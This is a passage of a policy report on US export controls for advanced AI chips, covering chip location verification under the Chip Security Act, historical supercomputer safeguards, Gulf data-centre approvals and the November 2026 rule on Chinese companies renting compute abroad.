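- another method, or a combination, that can show with significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a country of concern

The attestation option also requires an American company or its subsidiary to keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The hypothetical Johor company therefore could not qualify just by signing a letter.

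Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept an attestation from Microsoft in Norway but require pings from a new cloud company in Malaysia. Stricter requirements would then apply where the risk is higher, but the same flexibility would allow Commerce to comply with the law without requiring pings anywhere.

| Step | Deadline in the June text | Date if the bill became law on 31 December 2026 |
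|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the planned mechanisms | 210 days after enactment | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days after enactment | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirements | One year after enactment | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of improved mechanisms | Two years after enactment | 31 December 2028 |
| Last date to require those improvements | Two years after that assessment | 31 December 2030 |

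The original bill would have imposed the first requirements after 180 days. The sponsors' July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended that to one year. Rehman considers the deadlines far too long. Commerce could act before them, but chips could still be exported for more than a year without any new check. The requirement applies when a chip is exported or changes hands, so it probably wouldn't cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with the same owner.

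The reporting duty has also changed. Under the 2025 draft, a licence holder had to report "credible information" that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that somebody had tampered with it. The committee's March 2026 text required a report whenever the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. This is much stricter, because a chip that stopped responding for long enough would have to be reported even without other evidence. The June text has the same trigger but makes the duty optional, since the final rule "may" include it. Without the duty, Nvidia or a cloud company could decide for itself whether chips that had stopped responding were suspicious enough to report.

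Commerce would gain the power to verify where exported chips are and who owns them. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and user, but would not have to. It could waive the requirements if they both unduly burdened American competitiveness and let too many foreign chips escape them. It would first have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten more full-time staff at BIS and cost a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is roughly the price of 400 H200s, a small price for a working system. But ten people could not run a worldwide inspection programme, so the companies would have to do most of the work.

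### What Nvidia told Foster

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

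Foster has an interest in showing that his bill would work, so his account of a private conversation is weak evidence on its own. But Nvidia's later actions support his account. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which it described as a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of products. CAIS Action Fund also cites working prototypes of ping-based verification on Nvidia chips.

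The association and Foster may partly be talking about different things. Timing a reply from a chip whose owner wants to cooperate is clearly feasible. A system that covers hundreds of thousands of chips in dozens of countries, and works even when owners try to defeat it, is much harder to build, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one. The June text requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, and it does not require changes to hardware. The first version would therefore probably be good enough to catch careless smugglers but not the most capable ones, who would be left to later versions.

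FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a tougher policy on China, supports the bill because location checks would fill a gap in enforcement. That seems right, since BIS depends on tips, paperwork and a few visits. Even a system that missed half of all diverted chips could give it many more leads.

### Back doors and remote shut-off

The Chinese government has treated tracking as a security threat to its own companies. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways to bypass a system's normal security) in its H20 chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. The regulator did not publish evidence that the H20 had a back door.

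Nvidia denied it the following week, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely. Nvidia argued that such features would give hackers a way in, and that no secret back door could be good. It also had a commercial reason to say so, since Chinese customers were deciding whether to buy the H20.

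The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares mandatory chip security features with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s. The government wanted to be able to obtain the keys to encrypted calls and listen to them. Only one commercial phone used the chip, and political support collapsed.

The comparison with the Clipper chip fits a kill switch better than a ping. The Clipper chip was meant to give the government access to private conversations, whereas a timed reply reveals a chip's identity and rough distance and need not touch the customer's data. Chipmakers can also publish the software, as Nvidia has done with Fleet Intelligence. Still, any extra program that communicates with outside servers needs protection, and a central record of where hundreds of thousands of AI chips are would be a tempting target for spies.

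The June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a permitted area). This is not a ban on such requirements, because the text also leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged. In the July 2025 draft, the sponsors considered a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work and of "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing, but the June text requires neither.

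Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. Such a system could require each chip to have a signed permit that had to be renewed regularly. If permits lasted 30 days, a smuggler could use a stolen chip for a month at most, or less than 2% of its useful life if that were five years. The chip would stop working when its permit expired, so BIS would not have to find it first.

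The same feature would make every honest customer depend on renewal. A long failure at the licensing service could stop data centres around the world, and a hacker who stole the signing key could issue permits to anyone. Foreign governments would also worry that the US government might withhold renewals during a trade dispute. Longer permits would make outages less dangerous, but they would also give smugglers more time before the chips stop working. A location check avoids these risks because the worst direct harm it can do to a customer is a false alarm.

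### Would BIS approve more exports?

Supporters say location checks would help sales. CAIS Action Fund argues that BIS must now choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and approvals that allow a lot of smuggling. It says BIS could safely approve more sales if it had a way to detect diversion. The 2025 draft included a similar hope for "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. The June text requires Commerce to recommend any changes that would make the controls more flexible for chips with security mechanisms.

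Some sellers would welcome that exchange. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with an office in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval. But none of these texts requires BIS to approve anything, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the act to lead to more licence denials.

Whether more approvals would be safe depends on why BIS refused the sale in the first place. Suppose it fears that 5% of the chips sold to a group of data centres in Southeast Asia will end up in China. If it approves 10,000 H200s, it expects to lose 500. If location checks reduced the loss to 1%, it could approve 50,000 and still lose only 500:

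50,000 × 1% = 500

On those assumptions, the checks would allow five times the exports with no extra diversion, which would benefit American companies and their customers.

Location checks would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips, however, because a rented chip could stay in the approved building and answer its ping on time. If Chinese companies rented 10% of the chips in those data centres, they could use 1,000 chips after the smaller sale and 5,000 after the larger one. The extra 4,000 would provide about 63 million TPP, more than five times the licence threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule.

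Sales to approved buyers in China present a similar problem. A location check could help show that Tencent's licensed H200s were still in its data centre, if Tencent and the Chinese government allowed it. It would not show whether Tencent had used them for an online game or for a customer with military ties.

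## Security rules for computing sites abroad, from 1990s supercomputers to Gulf data centres

The United States has sometimes set rules for computing sites abroad to control what people compute with American hardware as well as where it is. To get the hardware, the operator accepts terms on guards, staff, networks, permitted users, logs and inspections. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) likewise describes an expectation that data centres maintain American security guardrails in exchange for controlled technology.

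The practice of exporting advanced computers under security rules is about forty years old. In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States sold supercomputers, the fastest machines of their day, to several countries it did not fully trust. The same machine could forecast the weather or help design a nuclear weapon, so American officials wanted a say in who used it.

### India's weather computer

India wanted to buy an American supercomputer to predict the monsoon. American negotiators asked that Americans operate it and be allowed to make surprise inspections, but India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty. By December 1986 the Americans had reportedly dropped them (The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*). The next year India settled for a less powerful Cray with one processor instead of two (Los Angeles Times' *India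 Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). The United States still directly handled the machine's security until 1994 (Martin and Raghuram, 1996, *Fray over Cray*).

The rules had some effect. In 1992 the Times of India reported that scientists had tried to use the Cray supercomputer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and missiles, and had been turned away. The manufacturer cited this as proof that safeguards worked, according to a 1993 article by Stuart Auerbach reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). The report is decent evidence that the site refused people who asked openly, but not that it prevented covert use, because newspapers would not have heard about a weather scientist quietly running a colleague's program.

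A second sale, of a $10 million Cray for a research institute in Bangalore, collapsed in December 1992 after American officials had argued for two years about the safeguards. India had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times more powerful than the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and that two Russian institutes had bought Params. India could use Params in its nuclear programme without asking anyone's permission. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against such exports, said that forcing India to build its own machine vindicated the policy.

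### What a full security plan required

The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, listed more than thirty possible safeguards in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). As an example, suppose a physicist at a foreign university wanted to run a program on an American supercomputer with all of these safeguards in place.

1. A group of experts from the university's departments reviewed the project.
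2. A technical committee, including at least one employee of the exporter, approved the physicist's account. Security staff issued a password and changed it at unpredictable intervals.
3. The physicist wrote and tested the program in a "development mode" with limited computing resources, and security staff could inspect it.
4. Before a full run, the security staff and the exporter's representatives certified that the program matched the approved use. Changing it afterwards required their approval.
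5. The computer recorded a statistical profile of each full run. Staff inspected the logs daily and kept them for at least a year.

The computer could not join an outside network without American permission. Only the exporter's staff could repair it or change the source code of its operating system, and they locked away the few spare parts kept on site. An independent consultant audited the site every quarter at the user's expense, and American officials or the exporter could inspect it at short notice. If the user broke the rules, the United States could stop the supply of spare parts.

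Few buyers would have faced the whole list, because officials chose the terms case by case. BIS later published a much shorter standard plan, *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. It still required a secure building, two years of logs, permission for remote access and short-notice inspections, but it no longer placed the exporter's staff on site or required them to do all repairs. The requirement for a plan was written for earlier supercomputers, but a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, checked in August 2026, still includes it for high-performance computers.

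### Fewer licences, fewer plans

The 1996 rule also let exporters ship many more computers without a licence, and therefore without a security plan. It sorted countries into four tiers and measured computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. In the third tier, which included China, India, Russia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, civilian buyers could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Military and weapons users needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS, and the exporter had to decide which kind of customer it had.

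Experts from five agencies voted against selling Israel's Ministry of Defense a 2,625-MTOPS Cray computer for a secret site that Americans could not enter. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that officials then approved the sale because machines below 7,000 MTOPS no longer counted as supercomputers and no longer needed a security plan, although the site was no easier to inspect.

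Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), examined the change in *Export Controls* (1998). Approved licences for high-performance computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. The administration had relied on a Stanford University study which argued that such machines were too widespread to control, but GAO found that the study offered no empirical evidence or analysis to support this. GAO also concluded that China, India and Russia could build only small numbers of weaker machines. American officials rated India's Param computer at about 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), though India would not let them test it. That rating makes the 28-fold advantage that Auerbach reported look less impressive.

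### The Russian nuclear laboratories

In late 1995 two American manufacturers applied for licences to sell computers to Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories. *Export Controls*, Harold Johnson's 1997 testimony to Congress for GAO, cites press reports that the stated purpose was to monitor pollution in groundwater and the atmosphere. The Commerce Department wanted more information about how the computers would be used and returned the applications without approving them.

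Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, obtained American computers despite US export controls. Arms Control Association's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* (1998) reports that an IBM subsidiary, helped by two Russian companies, sold the laboratory 17 computers for $2.1 million. The subsidiary sold 16 of them in September 1996, while its application to sell a different model was still pending. In January 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that the computers would help maintain the nuclear arsenal.

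Silicon Graphics, another American manufacturer, sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70. Johnson estimated that Russia's military and weapons laboratories probably had no computer above about 3,500 MTOPS before these sales. Linking the four machines would have given Chelyabinsk-70 about 9,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security later announced that Silicon Graphics had pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine and $182,000 in civil penalties.

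IBM's subsidiary also pleaded guilty and paid a fine of about four times the value of its sale. Russia refused to return 16 of the 17 computers and said it did not know where the other was. In September 1999, three years after the first sale, the U.S. and Russian governments announced that the 16 had moved to a civilian computing centre, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*.

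The sale had no licence and so no security plan, which meant that none of the safeguards on the 1996 list applied. The case therefore offers little evidence on whether those safeguards worked, but it shows how easily a seller could avoid the site rules by treating a weapons laboratory as an ordinary customer.

### One check in China

Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If any of five agencies objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, Commerce also "shall conduct post-shipment verification of each digital computer" above that level, and must explain to Congress any check it failed to do.

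The review before shipment found problems. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 notifications over about thirteen months, and 101 of them drew objections. Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had previously received American computers without a licence. Commerce eventually approved 16 of the 101 applications and attached a security plan to each.

The checks after shipment went badly. The table covers the first year of the law.

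| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| UAE | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Others | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Outside China, the US Commerce Department checked about half the computers. China agreed in June 1998 to allow visits, but would not let American officials see the 105 computers that exporters had already shipped there. Exporters sent another 82 without the Chinese certificate that the agreement required. The department thought it futile to ask for visits to any of them.

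Commerce reported all 104 completed checks as favourable, meaning that officials had seen the computer and nothing contradicted its approved use. That total excluded a case in which Commerce found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user, because it listed that check as unfinished.

Even a favourable result mostly confirmed where the machine was. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that it was easy to hide what a computer was doing, and that the officials who made the visits had no computer-specific training. A proper check would have required experts to examine the machine's internal data, which was costly and intrusive. The security plans gave American officials the right to read logs, make short-notice visits and monitor some computers remotely. By 1998 Commerce said it no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote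 monitoring. It regarded monitoring as ultimately the exporter's job.

### Approving a data centre in advance

The modern version of the bargain is the validated end-user programme for data centres, which BIS opened in October 2024. BIS examines a data centre once instead of judging each shipment, and in return the operator must comply with security conditions and admit American officials for reviews.

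Three months later the AI Diffusion Rule split the programme in two, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) sets out. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the favoured allies could get a universal authorisation to build in most of the world. Companies headquartered elsewhere, except in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, could get a national authorisation for one country. Both groups had to certify that they met baseline security obligations. If one company owned the chips and another ran them under a universal authorisation, the operator needed its own approval. BIS also required 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site.

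The universal authorisation limited where a company could put its computing power. An American company with the equivalent of a million H200s could keep at most 500,000 outside the United States, at most 250,000 outside the favoured countries, and at most 70,000 in any one country outside that group. These limits cap how much computing power is lost if an adversary gains control of a whole site, which guards and logs can't do.

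The baseline security obligations were never tested in practice. Operators had until 15 January 2026 to comply, but BIS had announced eight months earlier that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The 2024 programme can outlast that rule because BIS created it earlier, in a separate regulation. The two classes of authorisation and their geographical limits came from the rule itself, so they have no separate legal basis. BIS can also write site rules into an individual licence, whether or not the programme survives.

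### Protecting the weights

A trained model's weights are a file, so they are more portable than a data centre's chips, and anyone who copies them has the model without needing the cluster that trained it. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its exception for allied companies required the weights to stay in facilities that met the baseline security obligations. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public, and closed models less powerful than the best public ones (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg).

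Guards and locks do little to protect a file. As a hypothetical case, a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte:

8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds

An intruder with a fast connection could copy the model's weights in about 13 minutes. If the site limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 million bits per second, the same theft would take more than nine days, and somebody might notice. A chatbot's answers are short text, so the limit needn't stop the site from serving customers. It would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so the site also needs rules on staff and on who may enter the server rooms.

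### The Gulf approvals

Exports of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia have required a licence since 2023, as Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, noted in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Both countries have cheap energy and state money for very large data centres, and both do business with China.

Microsoft has run chips in the UAE under American licences since the Biden administration. In November 2025 it said it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there, and that the Trump administration had licensed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. If Microsoft calculated the equivalents by total processing performance (TPP), that is roughly 7,000 H200s already there and another 19,000 licensed. Microsoft operates the chips itself and rents computing capacity to customers.

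The same month, the Commerce Department authorised two Gulf companies to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. One was G42, an Emirati AI company whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. The other was Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up. Even at the lower TPP of Nvidia's B200, each approval comes to:

35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP

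By comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for a whole middle-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, according to Hogan Lovells. That allocation did not include chips that American cloud companies installed under universal authorisations, and a government could have doubled it by giving security assurances. Still, one Emirati company got permission for more than the UAE's entire basic allocation under the rule.

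Commerce said the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements, but its announcement did not list them, so it left unclear whether G42 had to keep logs, admit inspectors at short notice or bar particular customers. The approvals also set only a maximum for purchases, so they do not show how many chips arrived.

Operators vary from site to site. G42 is building a large campus in Abu Dhabi, and under the plan announced in May 2025, OpenAI and Oracle would operate the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster there. Humain develops its own data centres and has signed up American companies as customers and partners. BIS, as the licensing authority, is responsible for checking compliance, and between visits it relies mainly on the operators' own reports.

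### Who holds the passwords

The supercomputer security plans were designed for buyers who might cheat, so the strictest placed the exporter's employees in the computer room. An American cloud company can provide similar supervision in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft and Oracle are directly subject to American law and have far more to lose than one site's revenue. But their presence protects the site only if they control the accounts, the logs and physical access. A contract with an American company would provide much less protection if G42 built the site and supplied the technicians.

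A site that G42 ran for itself would need more outside checking, because American officials who suspected misuse would have to ask the UAE's government for help, and the official responsible for the country's national security chairs G42. American officials had a similar difficulty with the Israeli ministry's secret site. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. This shows that it will make substantial concessions to get American technology, but not how it would behave once it had enough.

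### What an inspector could find

In 1998 American officials checked 11 of 20 computers in the UAE and 2 of 8 in Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department planned to visit most of the rest, so the gaps were due more to limited staff than to refused access. The Gulf governments now want far more from the United States, so they have more reason to let inspectors in.

Inspectors could confirm the location of chips more easily than earlier inspectors did, because Nvidia's attestation software covers the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300.

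Checking how a computing site is used is harder than it was in the 1990s. A committee could review every project on a university's only supercomputer, but a cloud data centre may run millions of jobs for customers who encrypt their data. Inspectors could detect large jobs more easily than small ones. If an H200 performs about 400 trillion useful operations per second in training, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 290 days on 10,000 chips. The operator's logs would show a job of that size even if nobody could read the data, but a weapons calculation that ran on 200 chips for a weekend would look like any other customer's work.

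The standard supercomputer plan also defined "computational access" as the ability to create, load or run a program, which excluded people who only sent data to an approved program, as bank customers do. By that definition, a company that rents servers has computational access, but someone who types questions into a chatbot does not. BIS could then concentrate its inspections on a few hundred renters rather than the millions of people who use their products.

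### Spare parts and the next shipment

A Cray was a rare machine that needed specialists, so a monopoly on repairs gave the exporter real power over the owner. The IBM computers at Arzamas-16 were commercial models, and Russia held on to them for three years despite American protests. AI servers are closer to the IBM machines. Suppose 5% of a cluster's chips fail each year and the United States cuts off replacements:

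0.95<sup>5</sup> = 0.77

After five years the owner would still have 77% of the chips, though they would be fairly old by then. Ordinary drivers keep working after the updates stop. Withholding software would hurt the owner more if the chips needed a regularly renewed permit to run.

Control over future supply gives the United States stronger leverage. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement could let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, more than 14 times the number later approved for G42. As long as BIS releases chips in stages, an operator that cheats with one batch risks losing the next.

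The threat to stop shipments is weaker if the buyer has an alternative, as India did once it had the Param supercomputer, or if Washington doesn't want to carry it out. Stopping shipments to Abu Dhabi would also deprive American companies of computing capacity they had planned there, and they would lobby against it.

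## Controls on renting chips in other countries

The United States can impose site rules only on an operator that needs a licence, and until November 2026 most data centres in Southeast Asia did not need one. A Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia B200s could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

This was legal because BIS did not count renting out computing capacity as an export. It had long taken a similar view of software on a remote server. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS did not consider this an export as long as foreign customers could use the program without downloading it or receiving its code.

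Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, points out that BIS could have restricted rentals earlier by attaching conditions to chip exports. Officials may have had reasons not to. Rentals brought American companies business and could give American intelligence agencies a view of what Chinese developers were doing. Allowing rentals also meant that Washington could threaten to restrict them later.

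### What Chinese companies rented

Alibaba and ByteDance were training their leading models in Southeast Asia by late 2025. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Chinese companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. A Chinese-owned data centre would have needed a licence to buy the chips. One operator in Singapore called the business "all legally compliant".

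Journalists have found the size of a few contracts. Tan cites two, one with INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, and one with Tencent, which agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes a third, ByteDance's plan to use chips owned by Aolani, a Malaysian cloud company. The table uses the TPP of an ordinary B200, about 36,000, for all three.

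| Customer | Provider | Blackwell chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the 12 million TPP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | A data centre in Indonesia | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance | Aolani, in Malaysia | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

Aolani had previously operated about $100 million worth of hardware, and the ByteDance project was worth more than $2.5 billion. A seller might have seen that jump as a red flag, but everybody knew the customer was ByteDance. Nvidia said it had no objection and that the deal complied with the export controls.

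The total rented is much harder to estimate because cloud companies do not publish how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a median estimate of about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its analyst assigned a range of sizes to each known project, added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and scaled up the result to allow for unreported rentals. The largest source of uncertainty was a single cluster in Johor, which Oracle runs for ByteDance.

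If the median is right, Chinese companies got more than twice as much compute by renting chips as by smuggling them, and rentals made up more than a third of all the compute available to China. The same analyst estimates the smuggled compute at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated upper and lower bounds for such an estimate. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Subtracting the chips that went to China, to companies without a cloud business and to the leading American AI developers left about 9 million that Chinese companies could in theory have rented. The rentals that journalists had reported added up to 670,000, which King used as the lower bound. King thinks the true number is probably closer to the lower bound. That fits ChinaTalk's estimate, but the two are not really independent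 because they rely on much the same news reports.

The delay in communicating with distant data centres seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using this capacity for large training runs, although ChinaTalk's analyst thought it might. During training, nearly all of the data moves between chips in the same building, and progress reports can reach a developer in Beijing a tenth of a second later without slowing the work. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader commented under the ChinaTalk article.

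### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Most of the relevant customers are Chinese.

BIS still controls the movement of chips, but it now also asks who will use them on arrival. It does not treat remote access itself as an export, although some news reports said it does. A supplier can't avoid the question by shipping chips inside a foreign-made server because, according to Morrison Foerster, the usual exemption for foreign products with a small American content does not apply.

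Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H200s in January 2027 to serve Japanese banks. The sale needs no licence. In June the banks leave, and a Chinese AI company wants to rent 1,000 of the chips, which total about 15.8 million TPP. The data centre now needs a licence even though the chips have not moved, because the export regulations count a change of use within a country as a transfer. A later owner who had no part in the original sale would need one too.

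*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS made an exception for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person. The exception should help companies like ByteDance run apps outside China without having to apply for a licence.

Compliance is hard to check because the same chip can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within hours. Data centre operators can see how many chips a customer is using and how busy they are, and a run that keeps thousands of chips at full load for two months would look suspicious. But the customer could be training a recommendation system, and an operator that cannot read the customer's data might have to accept its description of the job.

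The rule also narrows how chip factories and packaging companies can show that a chip they make for certain designers is not a restricted AI chip.

### About four racks

The threshold is easier to picture as hardware:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 newer chips

Nvidia's B200 reaches about 40,000 TPP when installed in the company's 72-chip racks. The threshold is therefore 300 of these chips, or a little over four racks. A data centre could rent four full racks to Chinese customers without a licence, but a fifth would exceed the limit. The threshold is equivalent to about 95 H200 servers, which draw roughly a megawatt.

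This installation is small by 2026 standards but still useful. DeepSeek reported that the final training run and later training stages for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have about the same arithmetic speed as H200s. A company with 757 H200s could do the same work in about five months. Training a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or about 2.9 million chip-days, would take these chips more than ten years.

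The threshold therefore prevents a single data centre from training a leading model for a Chinese company, but still allows ample computing for adapting existing models or serving them to customers.

The threshold is worded in terms of TPP, which measures only speed, so on the face of it, a Chinese company that rented 800 H200s for a weekend would count the same as one that rented them for a year. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as issues companies should raise with BIS. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

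### Renting a little from many data centres

The limit applies to each data centre or group of "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If linked sites were counted separately, an operator could put 700 H200s in each of ten neighbouring buildings, connect them with fibre and rent all 7,000 to ByteDance.

A customer could still rent from ten unrelated operators. Whether that helps depends on the task. Training one large model across ten sites requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, and the connections needed for this could well make the sites count as linked. But the operators might not realise they were linked if the customer supplied the software that coordinated the work. Tan notes that customers can spread a training run over several clusters to hide its total size.

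Running a finished model requires much less coordination. A company can put a copy of the model in each data centre and send every user to whichever has room, so small sites suit it well. Suppose Chinese companies rented 757 H200s from each of 100 unrelated data centres:

757 × 100 = 75,700 H200s

That would be about 1.2 billion TPP without a licence, or about 7% of ChinaTalk's median estimate of what they were renting before. They would also have to negotiate 100 contracts and pay for less convenient capacity. Splitting orders could preserve a useful amount of compute, but replacing the Johor cluster this way would be difficult.

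### Finding out who the customer is

The rule is a control, but it depends on a safeguard, the know-your-customer (KYC) checks at the data centre. A chip supplier cannot tell whether a data centre's Chinese customers rent more than 12 million TPP unless the data centre knows which customers are Chinese.

In a hypothetical case, a data centre rents 400 H200s to each of three companies with Chinese parent companies. Each company's share is about 6.3 million TPP. If the operator identifies all three, it counts 19 million TPP and applies for a licence. If one rents through a shell company with a Singaporean director, the operator counts 12.7 million and still applies. If two do, it counts 6.3 million and rents out the chips without applying.

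The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so it still applies when the company rents through a shell, but such arrangements are hard to detect. A shell with no Chinese shareholders is as hard to spot when it rents chips as when it buys them, and its engineers can hide their location with a virtual private network. A genuine tenant might also sublet the chips.

The "knowledge" test is the same as for other chip sales and applies at the time of the transaction. A distributor that made honest enquiries and got false answers would probably not have broken the rule. If the data centre took on Chinese customers a year later, it would be mainly responsible, but it may have no staff or property in the United States.

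Cloud companies have some advantages over chip dealers in investigating customers. A dealer may see its customer once, whereas a cloud company sends an invoice every month, answers technical questions and can see when the chips are busy. Tan says that providers generally do not monitor what customers compute, though they have the technical ability to. However, cloud companies have less incentive to investigate than dealers do, because turning a customer away loses them the rent for every month afterward.

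Large renters are easier to screen than small ones. A new company with no revenue that wants to spend $1.2 billion on 15,000 B200s will attract questions from the data centre and the company's lenders, while one that wants 300 chips may not. Since ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba account for several of the largest known projects, data centres could remove a large part of the compute that Chinese companies rent by identifying just those three and their subsidiaries. Catching a hundred small renters would take much better checks and might reduce the total by less.

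The control would therefore still be useful even if screening were imperfect. If Chinese companies used shell companies to keep 20% of the capacity in ChinaTalk's estimate, they would retain about 205,000 H100-equivalents and lose 820,000. Before November 2026, renting to ByteDance was legal, so the same KYC checks would not have reduced its compute even if they had identified it every time.

### Data centres that already have Chinese customers

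Data centres that were already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". But Tan reports that Chinese customers reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

It is unclear what BIS can do to an operator that ignores the deadline. In many cases the chips arrived lawfully, and their owner may argue that continuing to serve the same customer changes neither the use nor the user. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's position on the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". The phrase "future export restrictions" suggests that BIS is relying on operators to comply because they need more chips.

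The same rule gives qualifying chip shipments that were on their way on 19 November until 21 December to finish their journey.

### Five countries that now need licences

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, no matter who rents the chips. The hypothetical company in Johor now needs a licence for its 2,000 H200s even if it plans to rent them all to Malaysian hospitals.

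BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. Four of them are in the region with most of the known smuggling cases and rental projects. A licence requirement lets BIS set conditions, such as a tenant list, a site plan or the inspections it could not require of Megaspeed.

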